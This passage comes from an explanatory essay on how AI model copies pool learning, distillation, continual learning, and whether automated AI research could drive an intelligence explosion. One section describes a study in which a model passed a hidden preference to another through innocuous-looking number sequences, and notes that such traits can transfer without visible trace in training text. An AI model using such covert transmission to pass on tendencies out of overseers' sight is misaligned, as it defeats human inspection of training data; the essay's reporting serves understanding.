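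Perona said in 2023 that no machine came close to even "a lousy biologist" at planning an experiment and interpreting the results. That is less clear now. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

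It is also getting harder to say what would prove LeCun right. The leading systems began by predicting text, but developers now also train them on images, use reinforcement learning and connect them to other software. If one of them matched people at everything, LeCun could say it was no longer just a language model, and his opponents could say it had developed from one. The dispute would be easier to settle if he named another task as specific as his example of the object on the table.

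## How machines share what they learn

A large language model learns less from each word than a person does, but it trains on far more words than anyone could read. A single copy of the network would take too long to get through them, so developers run many copies in parallel on different text and combine the results. In a 2025 lecture, summarised on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Geoffrey Hinton said digital machines have two "huge advantages" over people. Their knowledge can survive when their hardware is destroyed, and identical copies can pool what they learn, which he said makes them "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

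### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Hinton's argument in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* begins with mortal computation, an idea Seth also discusses. Engineers could give up the guarantee that a program will run on any digital computer and build learning machines from cheap, low-power analogue circuits, in which voltages vary continuously and no two devices behave quite alike. Each device would learn to exploit its own quirks, so the connection strengths that worked in one would be useless in another. The computation is called mortal because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

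No two brains have the same neurons with the same connections, so a complete list of one person's synaptic strengths would not help anyone else. People instead teach by speaking, writing and demonstrating, and the learner's brain has to find its own way to produce similar behaviour. Hinton describes education as "slow and painful" for this reason.

Mortal machines would also need a new way to learn. Backpropagation requires an accurate model of the hardware it adjusts, and Hinton says nobody has yet found a procedure for analogue hardware that scales nearly as well. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes one candidate, which runs the network forwards three times at each simulated time step and never works backwards from the error.

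The ability to share learning comes from digital hardware, so an emulated brain would have it too. Two copies of an emulation could pool their synaptic changes as long as their wiring stayed identical. If each copy grew its own new connections, as real brains do, they would gradually lose this ability.

### Averaging two copies

Suppose two copies of a network start with the same three weights. Copy A trains on medical text and copy B on legal text, and then the average of their changes is added to the starting weights in both copies.

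| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value in both copies | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Change in copy A | +0.10 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Change in copy B | +0.06 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Average change | +0.08 | −0.04 | 0 |
| New value in both copies | 0.58 | −0.24 | 0.80 |

Both kinds of text raised the first weight, so averaging keeps most of that change. Only the legal text affected the second weight, so averaging halves the change. The changes to the third weight cancel out.

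Hinton calls the process "very democratic" in a podcast excerpt published as CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. But averaging dilutes whatever only one copy has learned. With 10,000 copies, a change made by only one copy shrinks to a ten-thousandth of its size. Adding the changes instead would keep it at full strength, but would overshoot wherever the copies agree. In the example, the first weight would rise by 0.16, more than either copy's data warranted.

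Averaging does little harm in ordinary training, because there are many thousands of rounds and similar text is spread across all the copies. It would do more harm if the copies did different jobs. If only one of them had dealt with a particular supplier, a plain average would almost erase what it had learned about that supplier's invoices.

### A sentence and a trillion weights

Hinton usually compares a sentence, which he says carries about 100 bits, with one exchange of weights. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture he gave in Hobart, describes two digital agents sharing a billion bits, ten million times as much as a sentence. In the podcast, he says copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", which makes the ratio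 ten billion. The notes on a lecture by Daniliants, in *Hinton*, mention trillions of bits. The ratio depends mostly on the size of the network he has in mind.

His figure for a sentence is reasonable. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues found that speech carries about 39 bits a second, so a three-second sentence would carry about 117. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), from the French national research organisation CNRS, ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read out 15 short texts. The researchers multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. A syllable carries less information when the one before it makes it easy to guess. Spanish speakers produce syllables faster than Vietnamese speakers, but each Vietnamese syllable carries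 more information, so the two languages convey information at nearly the same rate.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the information rate of human behaviour in general at about 10 bits a second. Their example is a skilled typist who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. They collected rates for many other activities:

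| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (world record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

The figure for listening is lower than the figure for speaking mainly because the two were calculated with different measures of predictability. Coupé and colleagues considered only how well each syllable can be predicted from the one before it, while the estimate of one bit per character is based on everything a reader can use to guess what comes next.

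The average of 10 bits a second is not a firm limit on what a brain takes in. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. Pressing a key slightly harder would count for a pianist but not for a typist, whose text stays the same, so the rate depends partly on which task the researchers choose. People may also learn things without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply that such learning can involve very little information, and give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. If the kittens' brains fully adapted to seeing a 40-degree range of angles instead of 180, they learned log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This is weak evidence about unnoticed learning in general, since learning to recognise a few hundred faces must take far more than two bits.

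A trillion weights at 16 bits each come to 16 trillion bits. Machines can send them in 40 seconds over a link that carries 400 gigabits a second, a common speed in data centres. That speed is about 10 billion times the rate of speech and 40 billion times Zheng and Meister's figure. Even if their figure were a thousand times too low, the ratio would still be 40 million.

### Bits sent and bits learned

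Most of those bits don't need to be sent, though. In ordinary training, the copies combine their changes after every step. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed that they can do so much less often. Each copy takes many training steps alone. The program then averages the copies' total changes and moves the shared weights in that direction, with some momentum from earlier rounds. With eight copies, this method performed as well as fully synchronised training on a standard collection of web text, while communicating 500 times less.

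*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted scaling laws to the method, and *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) extended it by having the copies exchange their weights one part at a time while training continued.

A network also can't store as many bits as its weights take up. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which has no patterns and can only be memorised. If a random sequence takes 700 bits to write down, but only 100 using the trained model's predictions, the model has stored 600 bits of it. As the team added data, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

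Other set-ups give different values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits for random labels. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a trillion parameters could store 450 gigabytes, less than a quarter of what its copies send in one exchange.

That is still a lot compared with what a person learns. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. At the card champion's rate, the total would be about 7 gigabytes. The network could hold roughly 60 to 110 such lifetimes of information. Real people end up with less because they sleep, forget and spend hours learning nothing new. Hinton's claim that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person could therefore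 be right, but nobody has measured it.

The training text sets a much tighter limit on what one exchange can convey. Chinchilla's average loss of 1.97 equals about 2.8 bits per token, which is roughly how much new information each token gives a model that good. A copy that trains on a million tokens can't learn more than about 2.8 million bits from them, even if it then sends 16 trillion bits to the other copies.

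If 10,000 copies each train on a different million tokens, the total is up to 28 billion bits, and all of them can benefit from it. A person would have to listen nonstop for about 90 years, at 160 words a minute, to hear the same text. The ratio of ten billion greatly exaggerates how much the copies teach each other, but they do have an advantage, which comes mainly from the number of copies learning at once and much less from the size of the messages they exchange.

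The advantage shrinks when feedback is scarce. Suppose each copy spends an hour on a programming problem and the only feedback is whether its answer passed. That result provides at most one bit, so 10,000 copies together receive at most 10,000 bits in that hour, about as much as a person gets from 13 minutes of listening to English.

### Why separately trained networks don't average

Averaging the weights of several networks depends on each weight having the same function in every network. This is true of copies of one network that have not diverged too far, but usually false of networks that started from different random weights.

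A very small network shows why. It has one input, x, and two hidden units, and its output is

f(w₁x) + f(w₂x)

where f replaces negative numbers with zero. In the first network, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is −1. If x is 3, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0. If x is −3, they give 0 and 3. The network always outputs the size of x without its sign. In the second network, w₁ is −1 and w₂ is 1. The units have swapped places, but the output is identical. If we average the two networks, both weights become zero and the output is always 0. Both networks knew the right answer, and the average knows nothing.

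The units in a layer of 128 can be ordered in about 4 × 10²¹⁵ ways, and training picks one more or less by accident. In 2016, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google showed how this affects averaging two networks that recognise handwritten digits. The average did better than either network when both had started from the same random weights and trained on different pictures, but much worse when they had started from different weights.

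Software can sometimes find the matching units in two networks and put them in the same order before averaging the networks. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues did this in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) and averaged separately trained image networks with almost no loss in performance. The method worked best for very wide networks. If two networks have learned entirely different features, no reordering will make them match.

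The pooling Hinton describes therefore happens only between copies of the same model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cannot average their weights with each other, just as two people cannot average the connections in their brains.

### Teaching a network of a different design

Networks that don't share an origin can still learn from each other by distillation, in which a student network trains to imitate a teacher network's outputs. Hinton compares this to human teaching, but machines do it much better.

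Suppose the teacher sees a handwritten 2 that looks slightly like a 3. The label on the picture says only "2". The teacher gives a score to each possible digit, and these scores also show which mistakes would be reasonable. The program turns the scores z into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is the "temperature". If the scores for 2, 3 and 7 are 6, 3 and 0, then with T at 1 the probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. With T at 3, they become 67%, 24% and 9%, and the student can more easily learn that this 2 resembles a 3 more than a 7.

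Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean tested this in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In one experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. The student still learned something about the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the teacher gave for pictures of other digits. After they corrected the student's offset for the digit 3, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

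In distillation, a teacher language model can give the student a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, at each point in a text, whereas a human pupil hears only the word the teacher says. Distillation still takes much more computation than copying weights, because the teacher has to process a large amount of text and the student has to train on the results. Companies often keep their models' full probabilities private, so outsiders can train a student only on the generated text.

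A language model can pass a preference to another model through text that shows no visible sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues made a language model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained another copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose owls 12% of the time, while the newly trained copy chose them about 60% of the time. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. An exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which, according to a former OpenAI employee, had started from the same random weights.

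The mathematics explains why a common origin matters. Suppose that teacher and student began with the same weights, and training has since moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let g be the direction in which a change of weights raises the output fastest. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·Δ. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

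η(g·Δ)g

where η is the step size. To see whether this brings the student closer to the teacher, multiply it by Δ. The result is η(g·Δ)², which can't be negative. So whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher on it either moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves them no further away. If the two began with different weights, this argument doesn't apply.

Distillation between related models is therefore partly a slow form of weight sharing. A student model may acquire the teacher model's other tendencies along with what it is meant to learn, and reading the training text won't necessarily reveal them.

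### Learning after release

Copies of a language model can pool what they learn during training by averaging their weight changes. Once a company releases the model, the weights normally stay fixed, so conversations with customers produce no changes to average. Companies can use records of those conversations to train the next version, but this pools the copies' experience only once every few months and includes only what the company chose to keep.

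New learning can destroy old learning in a neural network, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to a number. When they then trained it to add two, it rapidly lost the ability to add one.

A single unit with two inputs can produce the problem. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0.5, so it correctly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Suppose it is then trained to output 0 when only the first input is 1. Training reduces w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged because the second input is 0. The unit now gets the new example right, but it outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 1. Training that alternated between the two examples would have reached weights of 0 and 1, which give the correct output for both.

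The simplest remedy is therefore rehearsal, which mixes old examples with new ones. It works well, but somebody has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed an alternative in 2017, called elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the loss:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ estimates how much earlier tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps important weights close to their old values and lets the others change more freely. The method let one network learn several Atari games in sequence, though it didn't play them as well as separate networks did.

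Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called an adapter. LoRA, the most popular kind, represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two narrow tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and an inner width of 16, developers train about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

Adapters seem able to store a lot of knowledge. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a capacity of 2 bits per adapter parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and says the true capacity may be higher. At that rate, an adapter with ten million parameters could store 20 million bits, or about four million words of English at one bit per character. But on several smaller models, adapters trained on the largest datasets learned only general statistics and did not measurably memorise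 any individual sequence. While an adapter is switched on, the model may also forget some of what it knew before.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a large table of memory slots and updates only those that the new text uses unusually heavily. After the models learned a set of new facts, their scores on older factual questions fell by 89% with ordinary training, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then update its weights from them. The model correctly answered 47% of questions about the passages without seeing them again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But its accuracy on earlier passages fell as it studied more of them.

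These methods greatly reduce forgetting in short experiments. None of these studies had a model do a job for months, learn from it throughout and keep its other abilities. As of October 2026, the main ways to give a released model new knowledge were still to train another version or to include the information as text in its input.

### Notes in place of weights

A program can save notes from one session with a model, search them later and add the relevant ones to the input of any copy of that model. In an accounts department, one copy could write that a certain supplier always sends invoices late, and the note would be available to all the others within seconds.

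Sharing written notes avoids many of the problems of sharing weights. Notes don't overwrite old abilities, a lesson isn't diluted when only one copy has learned it, and models with completely different designs can use them. An employer can read the notes, correct mistakes and keep confidential ones from other customers. It would be much harder to find one customer's secret in a trillion averaged weights.

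Machines can also communicate quickly through written notes. A note of 100,000 tokens, or about 77,000 English words, would take eight hours to read aloud at 160 words a minute, but a model can process it in well under a minute. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when software managed its working text, which suggests that a model can improve a lot through better handling of text while its weights stay fixed.

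But the program has to find the right note at the right time, and the model has to process it again each time it is used. Notes also suit facts and instructions better than skills. A bookkeeper who has checked thousands of invoices may sense that one looks wrong without being able to say why. A model could learn the same sense through changes to its weights, but a written description might help the other copies very little. Averaging would help most with this kind of knowledge, if developers could make it work after release.

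### What people share, and what identical copies lose

Hinton's comparison leaves out much of how people share knowledge. A sentence that might reach one listener in conversation can reach millions in a textbook, and since the invention of writing some knowledge has outlived the people who recorded it.

A count of bits also doesn't measure how useful a message is. "The bridge is closed" carries well under 100 bits and can save a driver three hours. A few words can tell a listener a lot because the speaker and listener already share a language and much knowledge about the world.

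People also don't need to know everything that others know. A patient benefits from a surgeon's training without acquiring any of it. Hospitals, courts and companies combine the work of specialists and preserve methods that no single employee fully understands. The fairest human comparison for a network of machine copies that pool what they learn is therefore an institution or a whole scientific field. Machines do have a clear advantage in replacing specialists. Training a new surgeon takes many years, but a company that loses a computer can load the same weights onto a new one.

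Copies that share everything also share their mistakes. If five independent reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing an error in a proof, the chance that all five miss it is 0.032%. If the reviewers are five copies of one model with the same blind spot, that chance could be close to 20%. Random variation in text generation makes the copies' output differ somewhat, but it won't reliably remove a fault in the weights.

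alexiglad, in *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, suggests that slow human teaching may even help creativity, because each learner ends up with a slightly different understanding of a subject. The post cites a 2023 study in which children were better than language models at discovering new causal relationships. Those models are now very old, and the study didn't test whether slow teaching was the cause. The argument about shared mistakes is stronger because it doesn't depend on how creative any one model is.

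Developers can make copies more varied by training them on different work, but this gradually weakens the advantage Hinton describes, because averaging the copies' weights becomes less useful as the weights drift apart. A company that wants a varied team of specialists may have to let them share most of what they learn in writing, as people do.

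## From matching people to exceeding them

If developers built a machine as good as a capable engineer or scientist at every part of the job, including the parts today's systems do badly, they could try to exceed human performance by running it faster, running many copies, or using it to design a better machine. Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, quality is the most likely to need a redesign.

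### Speed

A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while the circuits in a chip switch about two billion times a second. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts the difference at a factor of ten million. This difference alone does not establish that a machine would think ten million times as fast as a person.

Chips run much faster than neurons, but a synthetic brain wouldn't think faster than a person by the same factor. Billions of neurons work at once, and a chip needs an enormous number of steps to do what they do in a few. A language model has to run through its whole network for every token it writes. If it writes 60 tokens, or about 46 words, a second, a chip with two billion cycles a second goes through about 33 million cycles for each token. The model would then be about 17 times as fast as someone who speaks 160 words a minute, or about 3.5 tokens a second.

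Even that comparison is of limited use, since a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and the answer may be wrong. What matters to an employer is the time per finished task. If an attempt takes a hours, checking it takes c hours and the attempt succeeds with probability p, then the average time until one passes is

(a + c) / p

A model that takes half an hour to finish a job that would take a person eight hours looks 16 times as fast. If somebody spends an hour checking each attempt, and half of the attempts fail, the job takes three hours on average and the advantage falls to 2.7 times. This calculation favours the model, because it assumes that the checker catches every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

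Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some real cases, all self-reported. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to find the debugging setting responsible. Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days, which is 8 to 12 times as long if a day means eight hours. In a standard Anthropic test, Claude rewrites the code that trains a small AI model to make the code run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the size of this gain depends on how inefficient the original code was.

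Another of its cases depends mostly on the number of workers rather than their speed. Two researchers spent about a week on an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model under a weak model's supervision. They closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents used about ten times as many hours, at about $22.50 an hour. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

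### How many copies

Once a system is trained, the developer can use the same chips to run it. Suppose training takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over 100 days. That is

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the cluster could run about 58,000 brain-equivalents, but this number varies enormously across his range. The last column uses the rough estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s for Colossus 2.

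| FLOP/s to match one brain | Brain-equivalents on the training cluster | Brain-equivalents at 10²¹ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5.8 million | 100 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 580,000 | 10 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 58,000 | 1 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 5,800 | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 580 | 10,000 |

The developer gains the equivalent of a decent-sized research department at the top of the range and roughly the population of Denmark at the bottom. Machines can also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times an ordinary working week.

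Estimating how many copies of a language model could run at once requires no knowledge of brains. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, for N parameters and D tokens, and generating one token takes about 2 × N, so the computation that trained the model is enough to generate 3 × D tokens. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 5 × 10²⁶ operations will train a model with two trillion parameters on about 41 trillion tokens. If training takes 100 days, the same chips could generate about 120 trillion tokens over the next 100 days. A person who talked for eight hours a day would produce ten million tokens in that time. The cluster would therefore produce as much text as 12 million such people, or 1.2 million if generating text used the chips a tenth as efficiently as training does.

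The calculation makes it plausible that a machine that matched one researcher would soon match a great many. But a machine that produced as many words as a million people talking would not necessarily do the work of a million people, since a model may need 100,000 tokens for a problem that a person solves in a few minutes of thought.

Research output grows more slowly than the number of researchers, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Economists often assume that output rises with the number of researchers raised to a power λ. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers produce about 32 times as much. Identical copies of a synthetic brain might do worse, since they share the same blind spots.

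At Anthropic, the number of agents has already grown much faster than the pace of research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, several times the number of people who work on the most advanced AI worldwide. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's risk report that month said the company did not believe its AI research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. These agents are not the equals of researchers, so this doesn't show that agents who were would achieve as little, but it is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply count agents.

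### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for runaway improvement in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

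Good's step from a machine that beats people to one that improves on itself is sounder than it looks. People designed the machine, so if it is a better designer than they were, it should be able to design a better machine than itself. But Good compares the machine with individuals, and a modern AI system is the work of thousands of people over years, using billions of dollars' worth of chips. A machine could outdo each of them and still do worse than all of them together. Running many copies of the machine might close that gap, so Good's argument relies on the argument from numbers.

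Design is also only partly an intellectual activity. AI developers mostly find out whether an idea works by training a network and looking at the results, which takes chips and time.

An intelligence explosion requires each machine to design a better one, and the gains must not shrink too quickly. If the first redesign adds ten points of ability, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never passes 20 points.

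The time each generation takes also matters. Suppose instead that every redesign is an equally big step and the first takes 12 months. If each takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 24 months. But if none can take less than three months, the pace levels off at four steps a year. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite at a definite date unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. He also points out that growth can be faster than exponential and still be finite at every date. For example, a quantity could double in its first year, quadruple in its second and grow eightfold in its third.

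No real machine will become infinitely capable, so the strict mathematical definition of an explosion is a poor guide to what might happen. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* uses "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress compressed into months or less. By that definition, even the case with a three-month floor could qualify.

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published this as the summary of a September 2026 paper by Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others. They argue that only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI, and that automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more, who would then help build better successors. They think preliminary evidence suggests that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate.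 According to the Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026), they also accept that these obstacles, or a shortage of hardware, could slow or prevent the process. Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft signed in a personal capacity, according to the same report.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people, AI agents, testing software and data centres can form the loop together, provided the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. The argument therefore does not require a single program to rewrite its own code. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about AI participation in research, and the paper cautions that growth in this participation does not by itself demonstrate such a loop.

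### What the companies report

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research and development work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, but none was at AL5.

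Anthropic compiled the index from its own documents and Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. The 26% is also a share of the work, not a measure of speed. If that share took no time and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

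OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and OpenAI made the measurements itself. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The system is still some way from the researcher in Good's argument.

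Choosing what to work on remains the weak point. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which was told how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. The rise is evidence of improvement, but these figures don't show that the models outperform human researchers, as is sometimes claimed, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the humans chose badly. In 127 other cases, where the human's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

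Estimates of how much all this speeds up research differ widely. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. In March, the median guess among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives an outside guess of about 1.55 times, with low confidence, and predicts that well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

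An outside measure of the results would be better than any of these, and the closest to one is Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier estimate, using data to December 2025, was about 15. The trend did not visibly change as agents took over much of the coding at the leading companies, so the index shows no sign so far of an explosion under way. Agents may have prevented a slowdown, or their effect may take longer to appear.

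### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop has to be. They ask when progress would keep speeding up by itself, with no growth in the number of researchers, the supply of chips or any other outside input. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and research finds better algorithms. Progress feeds itself if

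r × e × k > 1

where

- r is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index
- k is the number of index points gained when algorithms become 2.72 times as efficient.

An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less training computation to reach a given level of ability. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research, which makes r about 1. In Epoch's data, k is about 6.5. So e must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point must make research at least 15% more productive. In other words, when algorithms become three times as efficient, the AI they produce must be good enough to triple the research effort.

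To see whether it is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model did little for productivity and take the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain at face value. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, below the 15% required. Redwood's guess of a 1.55-fold gain would give less than 3%. Both estimates cover only people's labour, which is one of the inputs to research.

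The calculation is useful but fragile, because e and r are both uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence about e, and they expect it to be rising. The value of r depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, for which they list estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year. If the true figure were 10-fold and the inputs still grew 3-fold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to roughly 7%. The loop would then be self-sustaining at 9% per point, though not at 3%. The feedback is probably too weak to sustain itself at present, but nobody outside the companies has the data to say by how much.

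In their model, progress can also accelerate rapidly and then slow down. Suppose that training depends on two procedures that use equal amounts of computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that procedure's computation to zero, training would still need half as much computation as before. Some procedures also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed. A company's progress might therefore accelerate rapidly for a few months and then return to its old pace.

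### Bottlenecks

The general rule behind the example of the two procedures is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Make 80% of a research project a hundred times as fast, and the project goes 4.8 times as fast. Make that 80% instantaneous and the answer is still only 5. Anthropic says it has met this problem already, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

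A single weak skill can hold back a very able machine in this way. Companies adapt by moving people to the slowest step or automating part of it. For example, Anthropic now has Claude review every change to its code, and found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If machines match people at every part of the job, no weak skill remains, so the objection applies mainly to the uneven systems that are likely to come first.

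Experiments are an obstacle that is harder to overcome. A training run that takes 100 days on the available chips would still take 100 days if a researcher thought a thousand times as fast as a person, and the wait would feel like 274 years to that researcher. Most experiments are much shorter, and a better researcher could learn more from each one, but they use a lot of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Running more artificial researchers would leave fewer chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra labour can make up for fewer experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

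Small experiments might not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues describe research in which algorithms for the initial training of language models improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. As an extreme case, they suppose that capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is the training computation and A the quality of the algorithms. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. At that point, even a million brilliant researchers could not increase capability without more chips. They add that algorithms may favour large scale only because developers kept buying more chips and looked for methods that suited them.

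The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, which is fast for heavy industry but slow compared with runaway growth. Higher AI revenue pays for more chips, but new chip factories and power stations take years to build. Developers also cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Phil Trammell, an economist who works with Epoch AI, argues in a July 2026 report cited by *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) that limits on parallel work could delay runaway growth even after research is fully automated.

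Outside AI research, results often take longer to arrive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to replace human researchers will compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. That is easier to believe of mathematics, where a computer can check a proof at once, than of medicine, where confirming that a drug is safe over 30 years of use requires somebody to take it for 30 years. The first machines to exceed people may therefore do so by a huge margin in software and mathematics, but by much less in medicine or engineering.

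None of these limits is a reason for progress to stop exactly at the human level. They affect how quickly machines would pass it and in which subjects. A system held back by slow experiments and scarce chips could still be far better than any person at choosing which experiments to run.

### Emulations as a workforce

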